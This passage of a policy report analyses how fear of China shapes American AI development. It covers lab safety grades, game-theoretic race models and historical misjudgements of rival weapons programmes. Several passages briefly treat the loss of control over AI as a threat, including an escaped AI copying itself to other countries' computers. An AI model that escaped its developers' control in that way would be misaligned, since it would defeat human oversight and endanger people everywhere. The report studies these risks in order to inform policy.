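| Z.ai | China | D |
| Meta | United States | D |
| DeepSeek | China | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | D− |

The Chinese companies scored badly, but so did xAI and Meta, which face American rules and have far more computing power. The main divide was between the three highest-scoring companies and everyone else. These grades fit the formal models, in which the follower takes fewer precautions than the leader, but companies that are behind may also have less money and fewer specialists for safety work. The grades predate Anthropic's new policy, the pauses and Zhipu's promise of billions for safety research.

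This kind of index rewards disclosure. A company that tests its models thoroughly but publishes nothing gets a low grade, while one that publishes an impressive framework and then ignores it may do well. Chinese developers also submit information to regulators, who license chatbots before the public can use them, and much of that information remains private. We therefore cannot use the institute's grades to judge how likely a DeepSeek model is to escape control compared with one from OpenAI.

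Anthropic promises to match its competitors' safety only if it has strong evidence that all those with highly capable models are careful. If a Chinese company with such a model took every precaution but kept them secret, that secrecy alone could release Anthropic from its promise.

### How strong the evidence is that China was the cause

Most of this evidence consists of reasons that companies and politicians gave for their own decisions, and they benefit from giving some reasons rather than others. Fear of being overtaken by China sounds better in Washington than pressure from shareholders, and a company that wants to appear responsible may prefer to blame its rivals' carelessness. We also can't observe what the same company would have done without a Chinese rival.

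Sudden changes in the Chinese threat offer the closest available test of whether fear of China makes American developers hurry. If it does, they should have spent less time testing models after DeepSeek's R1 made the contest look closer in January 2025. A researcher could compare how many days companies tested similar models before and after that month. Shorter testing could have other causes, though, because American companies were also releasing rival models and better tools may have made some tests faster.

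The chip rule of 16 November 2026 set Chinese companies back, which allows the opposite comparison. Anthropic announced its 14-day wait two weeks later, but the rule is unlikely to have been the main reason, because Anthropic had been calling for pacing since September. It would be much better evidence of China's influence if American companies lengthened their tests while Chinese models fell further behind and competition among American companies stayed just as fierce.

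So far, there is good evidence that competition in general led at least one company to promise less on safety, though the competitors that observers named were mostly American. The evidence that fear of China directly made any laboratory less careful is weak. There is stronger evidence that it affected the rules laboratories face, because officials and lobbyists openly used China as an argument against them.

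## How a wrong belief about a rival raises the risk

Fear of China influences the rules for American laboratories, whether or not the fear is accurate. An inaccurate fear adds to existential risk only if people would act more carefully if they knew the truth. Whether they would depends on what they are wrong about and what they think they could gain by racing.

### Three ways to misjudge a rival

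An American official can be wrong about what China wants, how far along it is, or how careful it is, and can make any of these mistakes without making the others. A Chinese company that wanted only to catch up could still be close behind and careless, so knowing its aims would not be enough to reassure its rivals.

*Misperception and the Causes of War* (Levy, 1983) separates mistakes about an adversary's intentions from mistakes about its capabilities. Intentions are harder to judge because different motives can produce the same behaviour, such as Beijing's refusal to slow down. *War and Misperception* (Jervis, 1988) observes that when another state unpleasantly surprises leaders, they usually think they misread its motives rather than its situation.

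Beliefs about China's data show how people can misjudge a rival's progress. Many Americans think China's surveillance system gives its AI companies training data that nobody else has. Qian replies that raw data is mainly useful in the first stage of training, when Chinese and American laboratories draw on largely the same internet. Only about 1.1 percent of web content is in Chinese. Progress at the frontier increasingly comes from later stages, which need specialised data that Chinese laboratories still have to buy. She cites an estimate that these stages took about 5 percent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined computing power in early 2024 and would take 55 percent by late 2026.

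People can also think China is further behind than it is. In June 2026 Tang Jie of Zhipu predicted that China would match Claude Mythos before the end of the year, and in August his company said it had done so. If that claim is true, anyone who counted on a longer lead in cyber capabilities was wrong.

Outsiders know least about how careful Chinese developers are. In July 2026 ChinaTalk imagined three ways Beijing might handle a Chinese model as good at hacking as Mythos. The developer might publish it for anyone to download, the government might give ministries and trusted companies access first, or the model might stay inside laboratories and ministries. In the last case foreigners would hear only rumours and could easily mistake a cautious decision for a secret weapons programme.

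A company that underestimates how careful its rival is can be led to gamble, even if everyone knows what the rival wants. Suppose, using invented figures, that an American company values its own safe AI at 1, a Chinese company's safe AI at 0.5, and an unsafe AI from either at 0. The American company could finish first by hurrying, but its AI would have only a 20 percent chance of being safe, so hurrying is worth 0.2. If the Chinese AI has a 60 percent chance of being safe, letting it win is worth 0.3, which is better. But if the American company wrongly believes the Chinese AI has only a 30 percent chance of being safe, letting it win seems worth only 0.15. The American company therefore hurries, and the risk of disaster rises from 40 to 80 percent.

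### Spirals of fear and failures of deterrence

A state in a security dilemma cannot make itself safer without making others less safe. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) contrasts states with householders, who can put bars on their windows without alarming anyone but criminals. Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same navy could raid other countries' coasts and cut off their trade.

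An American laboratory that guards its models against theft is acting defensively. A giant data centre's purpose is less clear, because a model trained there to keep America ahead could also attack Chinese computer networks. Chinese officials can't tell from satellite photographs which use the Americans intend.

Jervis's 1988 article describes two ways that misjudging an adversary can lead to war. In a spiral, two states could settle their differences, but each exaggerates the other's hostility and relies on threats, which confirm the other's fears and make the spiral worse. In a failure of deterrence, an aggressive state underestimates how willing others are to fight, sometimes because it mistook their offers of compromise for weakness.

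Jervis thinks people who argue about which of these models to apply mostly disagree about the other state's intentions, not about theory. Much of the argument over AI is likewise a disagreement about China's intentions. Someone who thinks China would settle for staying close behind may see chip controls as a provocation, while those who think it wants to dominate may see any loosening of the controls as an invitation.

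He thinks states overestimate hostility more often than they underestimate it. Leaders who know their own intentions are peaceful tend to assume that everyone else knows it too, so they take the other side's countermeasures as proof of aggression. They also notice dramatic threats more than quiet restraint. DeepSeek's release of R1 was dramatic in a way that Baidu's months of waiting for a chatbot licence were not. He supports his view with examples rather than a count, and he acknowledges that scholars study conflicts more than peaceful relationships, where perceptions may be different.

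Rising hostility doesn't prove that anyone has made a mistake. Japan and the United States grew more hostile throughout the 1930s mainly because their aims in China were incompatible. Correct beliefs don't always end a spiral either. Van Evera's *Three Types of Spirals* describes one kind in which a state knows that its security measures threaten others but takes them anyway.

*Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?* (Jervis, 2001) describes a "deep" security dilemma, in which both sides would give up the chance to expand if they could be safe, but technology or a shifting balance of power makes this impossible. If the first country with superintelligence could dominate all the others, the United States and China might be in a deep dilemma even if neither wanted to dominate anyone, because each would still have to worry about what the other's next leader might want.

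### A game in which a false belief is enough

The simplest case in which a false belief causes a race is an assurance game. Two countries each choose whether to develop AI carefully or race. The invented payoffs below are for one country, and the other's follow the same pattern.

| | If the rival is careful | If the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Being careful | 4 | 0 |
| Racing | 3 | 1 |

Each country does best by matching its rival's choice. Jervis calls this situation a Stag Hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if none of them leaves to chase a rabbit.

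Suppose a country thinks its rival will race with probability p. Being careful is then worth 4(1 − p) on average, and racing is worth 3(1 − p) + p, or 3 − 2p. Racing is better when

3 − 2p > 4 − 4p, or p > 0.5.

A country that believes there is a 30 percent chance its rival will race expects a payoff of 2.8 from being careful and 2.4 from racing, so it is careful. If it puts that chance at 70 percent, it expects 1.2 from being careful and 1.6 from racing, so it races, even though nothing about the rival has changed.

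If China would have been careful but the United States wrongly believes the 70 percent figure and races, the United States at first gets 3 and China gets 0. Once China sees this, it does better by racing too, and both countries get 1 instead of 4. Americans could then cite China's behaviour as proof that they had been right.

China may start racing before the United States does. Jervis points out that when a hunter in a stag hunt voices doubts about the others, they become more likely to think he will chase a rabbit, and so more likely to chase one themselves. A commission that publicly urges Congress to race to AGI may similarly make Beijing more likely to expect an American race and to start its own, even if Congress ignores the commission.

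Correcting a false belief about a rival helps only if it brings the estimated chance that the rival will race below the threshold at which racing is the better choice. An official who lowers the estimate from 90 to 60 percent will still race. The threshold also depends on how bad it is to be careful while a rival races. If the loser falls under the winner's control, and that outcome is valued at −3 instead of 0, racing is the better choice whenever the chance is above 20 percent. Jervis thinks the fear of being exploited drives the security dilemma most strongly. A hunter who will starve unless he eats today may chase a rabbit instead of helping to hunt a stag, even if he trusts his companions.

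Planners can also overlook the best outcome. Jervis quotes a 1903 British army memorandum about building a railway near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Its writer considered what would happen if only Britain built one, if only Russia did, or if both did, and concluded that Britain should build, without mentioning the possibility that neither would.

### When racing pays whatever the rival does

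Now suppose that racing against a careful rival is worth 5 instead of 3. Racing is then worth 5 − 4p on average, while being careful is still worth 4 − 4p. Racing is always worth 1 more, so a country should race even if it is certain its rival will be careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma. The argument from mistaken belief fails here because learning the truth about China would not make an American developer slow down.

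A false belief that a rival is determined to race can even make a country more careful. Suppose that racing alone is still worth 5 but that racing by both countries is the worst outcome, at −1, because two hasty developers are very likely to lose control. Racing is then the better choice only if the chance that the rival will race is below 50 percent. Jervis calls this game Chicken. The danger here is that a country underestimates its rival's determination and races when the rival does too.

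### Which game fits superintelligence

Whether racing alone is worth 3 or 5 depends on the value of winning and the risk of losing control. Suppose winning with a safe AI is worth 6 and a disaster is worth 0. A country that thinks racing carries a 50 percent risk of disaster expects a payoff of 3, and one that puts the risk at about 17 percent expects 5. If the other payoffs stay the same, the assurance game becomes a prisoner's dilemma when the perceived risk falls below a third. If a disaster is worth −6, because extinction is much worse than losing, that threshold falls to about 17 percent.

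Two officials can therefore agree completely about China and still be playing different games, because they disagree about how dangerous superintelligence is. Correcting beliefs about China can help only the official who already takes the danger seriously. The other may first need to change their mind about the danger.

Roussel and colleagues call the assurance game "Trust". In their "Preemption" world, both countries race because each fears the other's first-mover advantage more than a catastrophe. Preemption is most likely when the countries are nearly level. In their "Subversion" world, the leader fears a catastrophe and pauses, while a less fearful follower races for the chance to overtake.

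Their preprint argues that people increasingly see uncontrolled AI as a serious danger, which would make Trust more likely. It cites a 2023 YouGov poll in which 43 percent of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI could cause human extinction. Polls are only indirect evidence about the few people in Washington and Beijing who would decide whether to race, though elected politicians have some reason to notice them.

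Public statements suggest that Americans are divided between the two games. Amodei wants to slow down but says that if the US slowed down for longer than its lead, Chinese projects would pull ahead. This reasoning fits an assurance game, so evidence about China should matter to him. Trump says that whoever wins AI wins, which fits the prisoner's dilemma better because it implies that winning is valuable whatever China intends.

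The Chinese leadership's preferences are harder to infer. If Beijing would use an American pause to catch up, as some American hawks expect, it faces a prisoner's dilemma even if Washington does not. In that case, reassuring the Americans about China's aims would leave them open to exploitation.

The argument from mistaken belief is therefore strongest for Americans who would slow down if they expected China to be careful too. We don't know how many decision-makers are in this group.

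### How overestimating hostility reduces safety

A false belief can reduce safety without changing who is ahead. In the 2013 model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, the leader can choose a safety level of at most its lead divided by the follower's enmity (D/e). They assume that the leader knows how hostile the follower is, but this report extends the formula to a leader who is wrong about that.

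Suppose the lead is 0.3 and the follower's real enmity is 0.5. A leader who knows this chooses a safety level of 0.6, and the risk of disaster is 40 percent. A leader who believes the enmity is 1 chooses 0.3, and the risk rises to 70 percent. The leader gains nothing from the extra risk, since the follower would have let it win at a safety level of 0.6.

Enmity measures how much a country would mind losing, which is different from whether it aims at superintelligence, but the two are connected. A government has less reason to fear a rival's success if it doesn't expect superintelligence to give anyone a decisive advantage. An American who wrongly thinks Beijing does expect this will probably overestimate China's enmity.

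Underestimating the lead has the same effect. If the leader knows that the enmity is 0.5 but thinks its lead is 0.15 when it is actually 0.3, it again chooses a safety level of 0.3. So American companies could take too few precautions because they misjudge China's aims, its progress, or both.

### How the belief could come true

In an October 2026 paper, Rendall and colleagues warn that the American belief in a race could provoke a real one, which would bring the risks of losing the race, starting a war and losing control of AI. They say more about these dangers than about how the belief would come true, but Jervis's work suggests what the steps might be.

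American officials who believe in a race speed up their laboratories and restrict China's access to chips. They consider these measures defensive and assume that Beijing understands this. Chinese officials see a richer rival that is trying to dominate AI and hold them back, so they think it more likely that America is racing. If their estimate of that likelihood passes the threshold in the assurance game, they pool chips, stop publishing their best models and push their companies to move faster. American officials then see the behaviour they had feared.

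People who don't understand the security dilemma will probably mistake a rival's alarm for evidence of its guilt. Jervis gives an example from 1949, when the Senate was considering the NATO treaty and Secretary of State Dean Acheson suggested that any country that felt threatened by it should remember that "the guilty flee when no man pursueth". An American who thinks chip controls could threaten only an aggressor would likewise take a Chinese crash programme as evidence of aggressive intent.

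Rendall and colleagues point out that at most one country could win a race, and that it might not be the United States. This would be true even if the race began with a mistaken belief about a rival.

They expect a race to make war more likely, partly because nobody can count AI capabilities as they count planes or missiles. Each side might overestimate its own strength, and one might enter a crisis without knowing that hackers had already compromised its weapons. A state that was falling behind might let AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. A government might also be tempted to strike first if it feared, even wrongly, that a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage. Taiwan's importance in chipmaking would add to the danger.

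They also see reasons for doubt. Both countries have nuclear weapons, and officials who think superintelligence is science fiction are unlikely to start a war over it. But the same complacency would make those officials less likely to guard against losing control.

Rendall and colleagues think loss of control could be the worst of the three dangers. A race would take time and money from safety research, encourage secrecy, and make it harder for the two countries to work together on safety. The least cautious developer could decide the outcome for everyone. They cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, including several run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Many would have had no realistic chance of building a frontier model, but with so many projects, Washington and Beijing could not remove the danger just by trusting each other.

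### Whether American policy has changed Chinese aims

The prediction that China might feel compelled to race would be much stronger if Americans had already changed what Chinese leaders want. The clearest Chinese response so far was Beijing's push to match Claude Mythos, which was a reaction to an existing model rather than to American talk of a race.

Export controls have clearly given China more reason to make its own chips, but they probably added urgency to an aim it already had. The State Council's 2017 plan listed high-end chips among the things China lacked, five years before the US imposed broad controls in October 2022. According to Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026), Xi has said that AI will determine whether China can compete globally, and he wants an AI industry that does not depend on foreigners.

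In his July 2026 speech, Xi also opposed "placing one country's security over that of others". A country that feels threatened by a rival's security measures would describe the security dilemma in similar terms. The remark is weak evidence of his motives, though, because an aggressive government would have just as much reason to complain about restrictions on its technology.

Chinese companies' aims seem to follow American ones more closely. Alibaba's chief executive spoke of superintelligence three months after Zuckerberg's memo on the subject. On 12 June, Chow (2026) reported in *China races against US for AI's holy grail* that Chinese developers were trying to close the gap in self-improving AI, as Anthropic said Mythos was getting closer to self-improvement. Zhipu's two-year plan for self-improving AI came the following month. American progress may well have influenced these decisions,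 but companies also copy promising methods from competitors they don't fear. None of this shows that export controls or Washington's talk of a race led to the decisions.

American policy can also provoke China and hinder it at the same time. The November 2026 chip rule may have convinced some Chinese officials that they need to race, but it made racing harder.

There is good evidence that American actions have made China pursue chips and cyber capabilities more urgently, but no clear public evidence that they have led its leaders to aim at superintelligence. Such evidence may stay hidden for decades. Jervis argues that scholars need archives to determine whether the Cold War was a security dilemma, because hope of gain and fear of loss can produce the same hostile acts. A central Chinese AGI project that officials justified by pointing to an American one would be the best public sign that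 the belief in a race was coming true.

### If China is racing and Americans think it is not

The opposite mistake, thinking China is not racing when it is, could also be disastrous. Americans who made it might sell China advanced chips, guard their models poorly and take long pauses. In the assurance game, a country that is careful while its rival races gets a payoff of 0, but it would have got 1 if it had raced too.

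Jervis warns that people who are very alert to the security dilemma may treat an aggressor as an insecure state that needs reassurance. Many British leaders in the 1930s thought Hitler had limited grievances, and their attempts to conciliate him helped bring disaster on Europe. *Deterrence and Perception* adds that deterrence can fail if the two sides disagree about how much harm a threat would do or how likely it is. A Chinese leader who saw American pauses as weakness might respond by racing harder.

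The D/e formula allows a rough comparison of the two mistakes. The table again assumes a lead of 0.3. It also assumes that the follower can see how careful the leader is and that the leader does not correct its mistake in time.

| Follower's real enmity | What the leader believes | Leader's safety | Winner | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | Leader | 40% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.3 | Leader | 70% |
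| 1 | 1 | 0.3 | Leader | 70% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | Follower | About 70% |

A leader who underestimates a fully hostile follower chooses a safety level of 0.6, and the follower overtakes by choosing a level just under 0.3. The risk of disaster is about the same as if the leader had judged the follower correctly, but the follower wins the race and controls the AI if it is safe. In this calculation, only overestimating hostility makes a disaster more likely.

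That difference matters to people who fear a Chinese victory. Aschenbrenner thought superintelligence could make totalitarian rule permanent, which would be an existential catastrophe even if the AI worked as its owners intended. Rendall and colleagues call this fear reasonable, but add that an American monopoly could also help a dictator come to power in the United States.

Complacency can also raise the risk of disaster if it lets the leader's lead shrink. Suppose the American lead falls from 0.3 to 0.1 before Americans discover that China is racing. Against a fully hostile follower, the leader can then maintain a safety level of only 0.1 without being overtaken, and the risk of disaster is 90 percent. If the leader had recognised the threat earlier and kept its lead at 0.3, the risk would have been 70 percent.

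This mistake could become more likely if people keep relying on old evidence. In November 2026, jacquesthibs pointed out that Chinese companies' attitudes to superintelligence can change quickly. An American who was right about China in 2024 could be wrong two years later.

Racing can add to the danger even when a rival is peaceful, though some people consider it the safe choice when the rival's aims are uncertain. Jervis quotes a similar argument for arming against the Soviet Union, made by Richard Perle, a former American defence official. If the Soviets were aggressive, America would need more weapons, and if they were not, it would only have wasted some money. Jervis objects that a peaceful rival may feel threatened by the weapons and respond in kind. With superintelligence the harm could be greater still, because a country that raced when its rival was not racing would also have given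 up its own precautions.

Which mistake is worse depends on the payoffs. In the assurance game, a country that wrongly fears a race can get 1 instead of 4, a loss of 3, while a country that wrongly trusts its rival gets 0 instead of 1, a loss of 1. If falling under the winner's control is worth −3, the trusting country loses 4, and misplaced trust becomes the worse mistake. People who think a Chinese victory would be unbearable and the risk of losing control of AI is small therefore have some reason to prefer too much suspicion to too little.

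A country with a large margin of safety can wait for clearer evidence before it responds to an ambiguous threat. America's advantage in chips gives it some margin, but Beijing could reduce the warning time by pooling chips that Chinese companies already own. Jervis recommends policies that would avoid disaster whichever way a state had misjudged its rival, though he admits that neither governments nor scholars have fully worked out how to design them.

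## Three earlier weapons programmes that rivals misjudged

Outsiders cannot check American beliefs about China's aims against the Chinese leadership's private papers. Historians can check what people believed about three weapons programmes of the last century, because captured documents, satellite photographs and defectors later revealed what the rival had been doing. Americans overestimated Germany's work on an atomic bomb and the Soviet Union's missile force. Many people abroad underestimated the Soviet biological weapons programme.

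In *Are you really in a race?*, Belfield (2022) compares the German bomb and Soviet missile cases with AI. He fears that well-meaning researchers will support an American sprint to AGI because they wrongly believe that a rival, most likely China, has started one.

### The German atomic bomb

The physicists who urged the United States to build an atomic bomb feared that Germany would build one first. German chemists had discovered nuclear fission in 1938, and Germany still had some of the world's best physicists. In August 1939 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee, and Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt by letter.

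American scientists most feared a German bomb in mid-1942, once they were convinced that a bomb was feasible. Arthur Compton, who ran the project's laboratory in Chicago, wrote that June that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they "should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943". Compton had no access to intelligence about Germany, and assumed that German scientists were as clever as his colleagues and might have started earlier. His warning also supported his case for speeding up his own work.

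Compton was right about what the Germans knew but misjudged their plans. In the same month, the German government decided against a crash programme. Its experts thought a bomb would take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and the army needed the labour and materials for other weapons. Germany continued modest reactor research. The United States went into production, and in its peak year the Manhattan Project cost 0.4 percent of US economic output.

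The Allies discovered the mistake gradually. By the end of 1943 British intelligence had concluded that the German work was going nowhere. The British had a spy at a German scientific publisher, could easily follow the movements of the leading physicist Werner Heisenberg, and saw no sign of the factories that a bomb would need. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, agreed in January 1944 that a German bomb was unlikely, but wrote that as long as doubts remained, "we cannot afford to accept it as a final conclusion".

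In November 1944 the Alsos Mission, a team of scientists and intelligence officers who followed the advancing armies, captured German research papers in Strasbourg. The US Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944* quotes the mission's scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, who later called the papers "irrefutable documentary evidence" that Germany had no atomic weapons. At the time, however, neither he nor Groves was fully convinced until the Allies captured the German scientists and their materials in spring 1945.

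By then the work had another purpose. Vannevar Bush, who oversaw wartime science, had told Roosevelt in June 1943 that the programme's emphasis would shift if they meant to use the bomb against Japan rather than Germany. Japan had no serious bomb project, so the weapon was no longer a deterrent. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British team, left Los Alamos at the end of 1944 because he saw no reason to stay. According to Belfield, he was the only scientist to resign over the news about Germany.

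Belfield thinks the scientists were "arguably right" to start the project, given what they knew, although they may have brought nuclear weapons forward by a decade. That figure is a guess, because nobody knows what the United States would have done after the war without a bomb. The mistake about Germany explains why the project began, but not why it was still going in 1945.

### Whether the bomb would ignite the atmosphere

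The project's physicists also examined a danger that did not depend on any enemy. In 1942 Edward Teller asked whether the heat of an atomic explosion could start a fusion reaction in the air's nitrogen that might spread around the world. Hans Bethe calculated that it could not, because the hot gas would lose energy faster than the reaction could supply it.

The question came up again in July 1945, just before the first test in New Mexico. Enrico Fermi jokingly offered his colleagues bets on whether the bomb would ignite the atmosphere and, if so, whether it would destroy only New Mexico or the whole world. Teller and two colleagues completed a fuller written analysis in 1946, after the test. They confirmed that the reaction would not spread, but still recommended further work.

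The Germans worried about something similar. Belfield lists Heisenberg's failure to rule it out as one reason Germany held back, though cost and delay probably mattered more.

People in a race can therefore still ask whether their own technology could destroy them. But in this case a few physicists could study the question while everyone else carried on, and their answer was reassuring. We can't infer from this episode whether Groves would have accepted a six-month delay if Bethe had been unsure, and the formal models of AI races are about precautions that do cause delays.

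### The missile gap of 1957 to 1961

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could reach the United States, and in October it launched Sputnik. In December American intelligence agencies wrote that the Soviet missile programme might be on a "crash" basis. Officials feared that by about 1961 the Soviets could destroy most American bombers on the ground in a surprise attack. Daniel Ellsberg, then a young analyst at RAND, did not join its generous pension plan because he doubted he would live to collect it.

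The agencies had already made a similar mistake about bombers. In the JFK Library panel discussion *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*, the journalist Fred Kaplan says they had predicted 500 Soviet bombers by 1961. When CIA economists showed that Soviet factories could not build that many, analysts decided that the Soviets must be building missiles instead, and predicted 500 of those too.

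Parkinson and Potter (1975), in *Closing the Missile Gap*, a CIA history that is now declassified, compare the agencies' joint estimate of February 1960 with the number of launchers the Soviets really had:

| Date | Actual number | Joint estimate | Air Force estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

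Other counts differ slightly. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* gives only two Soviet ICBMs at the end of 1960.

The analysts saw the Soviets kept testing their first ICBM and reasonably assumed they would deploy it widely. They did not know that Soviet leaders had decided to build only a few. The missile was enormous, and its fuel had to be kept so cold that crews could not store it on board for long. A smaller missile was already in development.

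Air Force intelligence also disagreed with the other agencies about Soviet aims. Its chief believed the Soviets wanted "decisive military superiority". According to the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*, the majority thought that even 400 to 500 missiles in 1961 would not give the Soviets such superiority, because enough American bombers, missiles and submarines would survive to retaliate. The majority also saw no sign of the crash programme needed to build a force that large. Americans now disagree in much the same way about whether China expects a decisive advantage from superintelligence.

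By April 1960 analysts had examined about 95 suspected Soviet launch sites and confirmed only the test range, but the dispute continued. Roland Inlow, one of the analysts, estimated that a force of 500 missiles would need up to 500,000 construction workers, who would be hard to miss. Air Force officers replied that the agencies were overlooking the evidence. According to Kaplan, they showed slides of a medieval tower in Siberia and suggested that it might contain a missile.

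### Who gained from the missile gap

The Air Force could cite a large Soviet missile force to justify more American missiles and bombers. John F. Kennedy and other Democrats used the missile gap to attack the Eisenhower administration before the 1960 election. Day's *Of myths and missiles* rejects the common story that Kennedy was left uninformed until he became president. According to the Arms Control Association, administration officials had given Kennedy lower figures, but he chose to rely on the Air Force's.

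Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev also gained, at least for a while. He boasted that his factories turned out missiles "like sausages", and told his son that what mattered was that Americans believed in Soviet power. In 1959 CIA analysts believed his claim of mass production. A Chinese company that exaggerated its progress towards AGI could mislead Americans in the same way, even if it only wanted to impress investors.

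The American army and navy doubted the gap, and their low estimates were the closest to the truth. But neither service wanted to lose money to the Air Force, and Kaplan says officials took their estimates less seriously for that reason.

### How satellites corrected the estimates

In August 1960 an American satellite returned the first usable photographs of the Soviet Union from space. By the summer of 1961 analysts had used better pictures to identify Soviet launch complexes and found that many suspected sites were empty. Meanwhile, Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the CIA and the British, had told them that the missile gap was a hoax.

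Belfield dates the correction to June 1961, but that month's joint estimate still put the Soviet force at 50 to 100 launchers. The agencies cut this to between 10 and 25 in September, in an estimate printed in the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). The Air Force's intelligence chief still thought there had been about 50 that summer. The September estimate was also too high, but its forecast of 75 to 125 launchers for mid-1963 was right.

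The United States still built about 1,000 ICBMs, now out of fear of a future Soviet buildup rather than a mistaken belief about what the Soviets had already done. The historian Tim Naftali told the JFK Library panel that Kennedy asked his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, why the country had to buy so many. McNamara gave a political answer, saying that America might be behind in four years if the Soviets began a major programme the next day, and that nobody wanted to take that risk.

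Historians disagree about whether this build-up changed Soviet plans. Kaplan says it may have spurred the Soviets to match it, but notes that others think they would have built as many missiles anyway. Soviet engineers were probably working on a second generation of ICBMs by 1958, well before Kennedy took office, and Penkovsky warned that many missiles would eventually follow. But the American analysts had predicted in 1960 that new, better-protected American missile sites would steeply increase the number of missiles the Soviets needed. The build-up therefore probably had more effect on how many missiles the Soviets wanted than on whether they wanted a large force.

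In October 1961 the deputy defence secretary announced publicly that the United States was ahead. Naftali believes that Khrushchev, who could no longer bluff, tried to frighten the Americans by putting pressure on them around the world, and that this led to the Cuban missile crisis. By October 1962 the Soviets had six launch pads for their first ICBM and about 20 newer missiles, according to RussianSpaceWeb's *cuban missile crisis*. They could threaten American cities from Cuba with the shorter-range missiles they already had in large numbers.

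American analysts later made the opposite mistake. Wohlstetter (1974) argued that they underestimated how many missiles and bombers the Soviets would deploy, and that this error lasted far longer than the missile gap's three years or so.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

In November 1969 President Nixon ended the American programme to develop biological weapons, which use bacteria, viruses or toxins to harm people, animals or crops. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned such weapons for every country that joined. Britain's draft had provided for on-site inspections, but according to CISSM, a research centre at the University of Maryland, American and Soviet negotiators removed them. Governments therefore had no right to visit a laboratory they suspected.

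The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and secretly expanded its programme, partly through Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation. People who assumed that the Soviets were complying had little evidence to the contrary. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* quotes a description of American intelligence from the 1970s as "meager and often of dubious value". Much of the work also looked innocent, since a scientist who studies how germs behave in the air may be trying to protect hospital patients or to design a weapon. *Soviet Biological Warfare Threat*, a 1986 booklet from the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency, pointed out this difficulty.

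Some Americans did suspect a violation. After anthrax killed dozens of people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk in 1979, Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Documents published by the National Security Archive show that American analysts rejected this explanation and concluded that an accident had released spores into the air. But they could not tell from one accident how large the programme was.

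They learned much more in 1989, when a senior Soviet scientist defected to Britain. The United States and Britain protested, but Soviet officials decided to keep concealing the programme, according to History News Network's *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*. Kanatjan Alibekov, a colonel in the programme, later recalled taking the written denial to a deputy foreign minister, who said he knew none of it was true. The programme lasted until at least 1992, twenty years after the convention. NTI's *Russia Biological Overview* describes continuing Western concerns about whether Russia complies.

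The Soviets may also have misjudged the Americans. Belfield says they cheated on the convention at least partly because they assumed that the United States would cheat too. American agencies had encouraged this mistake. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014) describes a disinformation campaign in which a double agent told Moscow, even after Nixon's decision, that a secret American programme continued.

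Nobody has shown how much these messages influenced the Soviet leadership. Most of the people who later described the programme were too junior to know why their leaders had ordered it, and the officials and institutes that ran it had their own reasons to want it to grow. If the messages did influence the leadership, Americans helped provoke a programme that they then failed to detect.

### What the mistakes imply for judging China

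Americans both overestimated and underestimated the Soviet Union within a few years. Assuming the worst would have been badly wrong about Soviet missiles in 1960 but right about Soviet biological weapons in 1975. These cases can't show which mistake is more common, because they are famous for being mistakes. Belfield accepted this when a reader raised it, and said he meant his essay as a cautionary tale.

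The German and missile cases also suggest that learning a rival is weaker than feared has the most effect if it happens early. By late 1944 the Manhattan Project had factories and a huge budget, and the United States was still at war with Japan. By September 1961 the United States had a missile industry and a president who had campaigned on the missile gap. Proof that China was not racing might similarly do little to slow American companies that had already spent hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres.

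Verification mattered because it let people count weapons instead of arguing about motives. Satellites worked for missiles, whose launch sites were large and distinctive. They would have been little use for finding biological weapons laboratories, which could pass for medical ones, and the convention allowed no inspections. A giant Chinese data centre would be about as hard to hide as a missile complex, but a small team looking for a new method would be easier to hide, like a Soviet biological institute. A defector might again be the first to reveal it.

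### How AI differs from these weapons

Governments ran all of these weapons programmes and could end them, as Nixon did in 1969. Private companies build most frontier AI, and they earn money from the same models that bring them closer to superintelligence. A president who learned that China was not racing would still have to persuade or force the companies to slow down.

AI companies might not even hear the news. Gene Poteat, a former CIA officer, worked on missile guidance at Bell Telephone Laboratories in the 1950s. He told the JFK Library panel that people in the industry believed the Soviets had outgunned the United States and knew nothing of the intelligence. Unlike Poteat's colleagues, AI companies can test their rivals' published models themselves.

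AI capabilities are also harder to measure than missiles. Four missiles were plainly too few to destroy the American bomber force, whatever Khrushchev wanted. A chip count is harder to interpret, because a better algorithm can do more with the same chips. American officials could know exactly how many chips China had and still disagree about how close it was to superintelligence.

The most important difference is that a superintelligence its developers can't control might harm everyone even if no other country was trying to build one. A missile built because of a false alarm makes war more dangerous, but it stays in its silo unless people launch it. The physicists at Los Alamos also faced a danger that didn't depend on a rival when they asked whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere, but they could answer the question with known physics. AI developers have no comparable calculation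 to show whether a future system will escape their control.

The Sverdlovsk outbreak is a closer parallel to an AI accident than the missile gap is, because the Soviet programme killed Soviet citizens without any enemy attack. The outbreak stayed local because anthrax rarely spreads from person to person, whereas an escaped AI might copy itself to computers in other countries.

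## Whether to race, keep a lead or seek an agreement

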